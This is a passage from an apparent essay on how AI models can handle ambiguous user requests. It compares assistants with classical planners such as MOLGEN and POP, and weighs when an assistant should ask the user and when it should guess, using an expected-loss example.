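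The evidence for this design is indirect. Pike completed tasks faster with a similar record, but it received its plans ready-made. Lin and colleagues found that explicitly withdrawing the old interpretation reduced the traces it left. In a small controlled test, a model that resolved the ambiguity before answering made no wrong commitments and left no traces. That policy resembles two-phase reward learning. It causes little delay in a short conversation where the assistant has nothing else to do, but it would cause more in a long task with many steps that don't depend on the answer.

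A record is also unreliable if its dependencies are incomplete or wrong. If the model doesn't identify the tax question, the table has no third column and the program treats every step as safe. MOLGEN had the same weakness when its knowledge had gaps. A language model contains information on far more subjects than MOLGEN did, but it may also fill a gap with a plausible guess and enter the guess as a fact.

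### What transfers without a trustworthy belief

Dependency records transfer most easily because they require no probabilities. The program has to record that the chart depends on the tax question, but it doesn't have to estimate how likely the user is to want tax included.

Taking forced decisions first also carries over to learned agents, but only when the decisions really are forced. If the user has said that the chart must fit on a phone screen and only one layout does, the assistant loses nothing by choosing that layout immediately. But if several layouts are possible and the assistant has thought of only one interpretation of the request, the choice can look forced when it isn't. POP could trust a forced repair because it had counted all the alternatives that its actions allowed, whereas an assistant has counted only the wishes it thought of. The same restriction applies to reward-robust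 actions.

Like MOLGEN, an assistant can finish everything that doesn't need a guess, make one guess, keep the alternatives, and return to the work that the guess has made possible. But it also has to decide whether to guess at all, which requires knowing how likely it is to be wrong.

Suppose a question takes two minutes of the user's time and a wrong guess leads to 20 minutes of extra work. Guessing is better only if the chance of being wrong is below 10%. A model that estimates this chance at 5% will guess, because the expected loss is only one minute. If it is actually wrong 30% of the time, the average loss is six minutes, and it should have asked. Running the model several times and checking whether the answers agree may not reveal the error because, as Mehta and Datta point out, an agent that is confidently wrong can repeat its answer as consistently as one that is right.

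An assistant without reliable probabilities can still ask before any reward-dependent choice that would be hard to reverse, however confident it is, and guess when a mistake would be easy to fix. Under Sense Before Closing, the robot in the tool-box room similarly took every reading before it shut anything. The assistant would ask some unnecessary questions under this rule, and someone would have to identify the actions that are hard to undo, but a designer can do that without knowing what the user wants.
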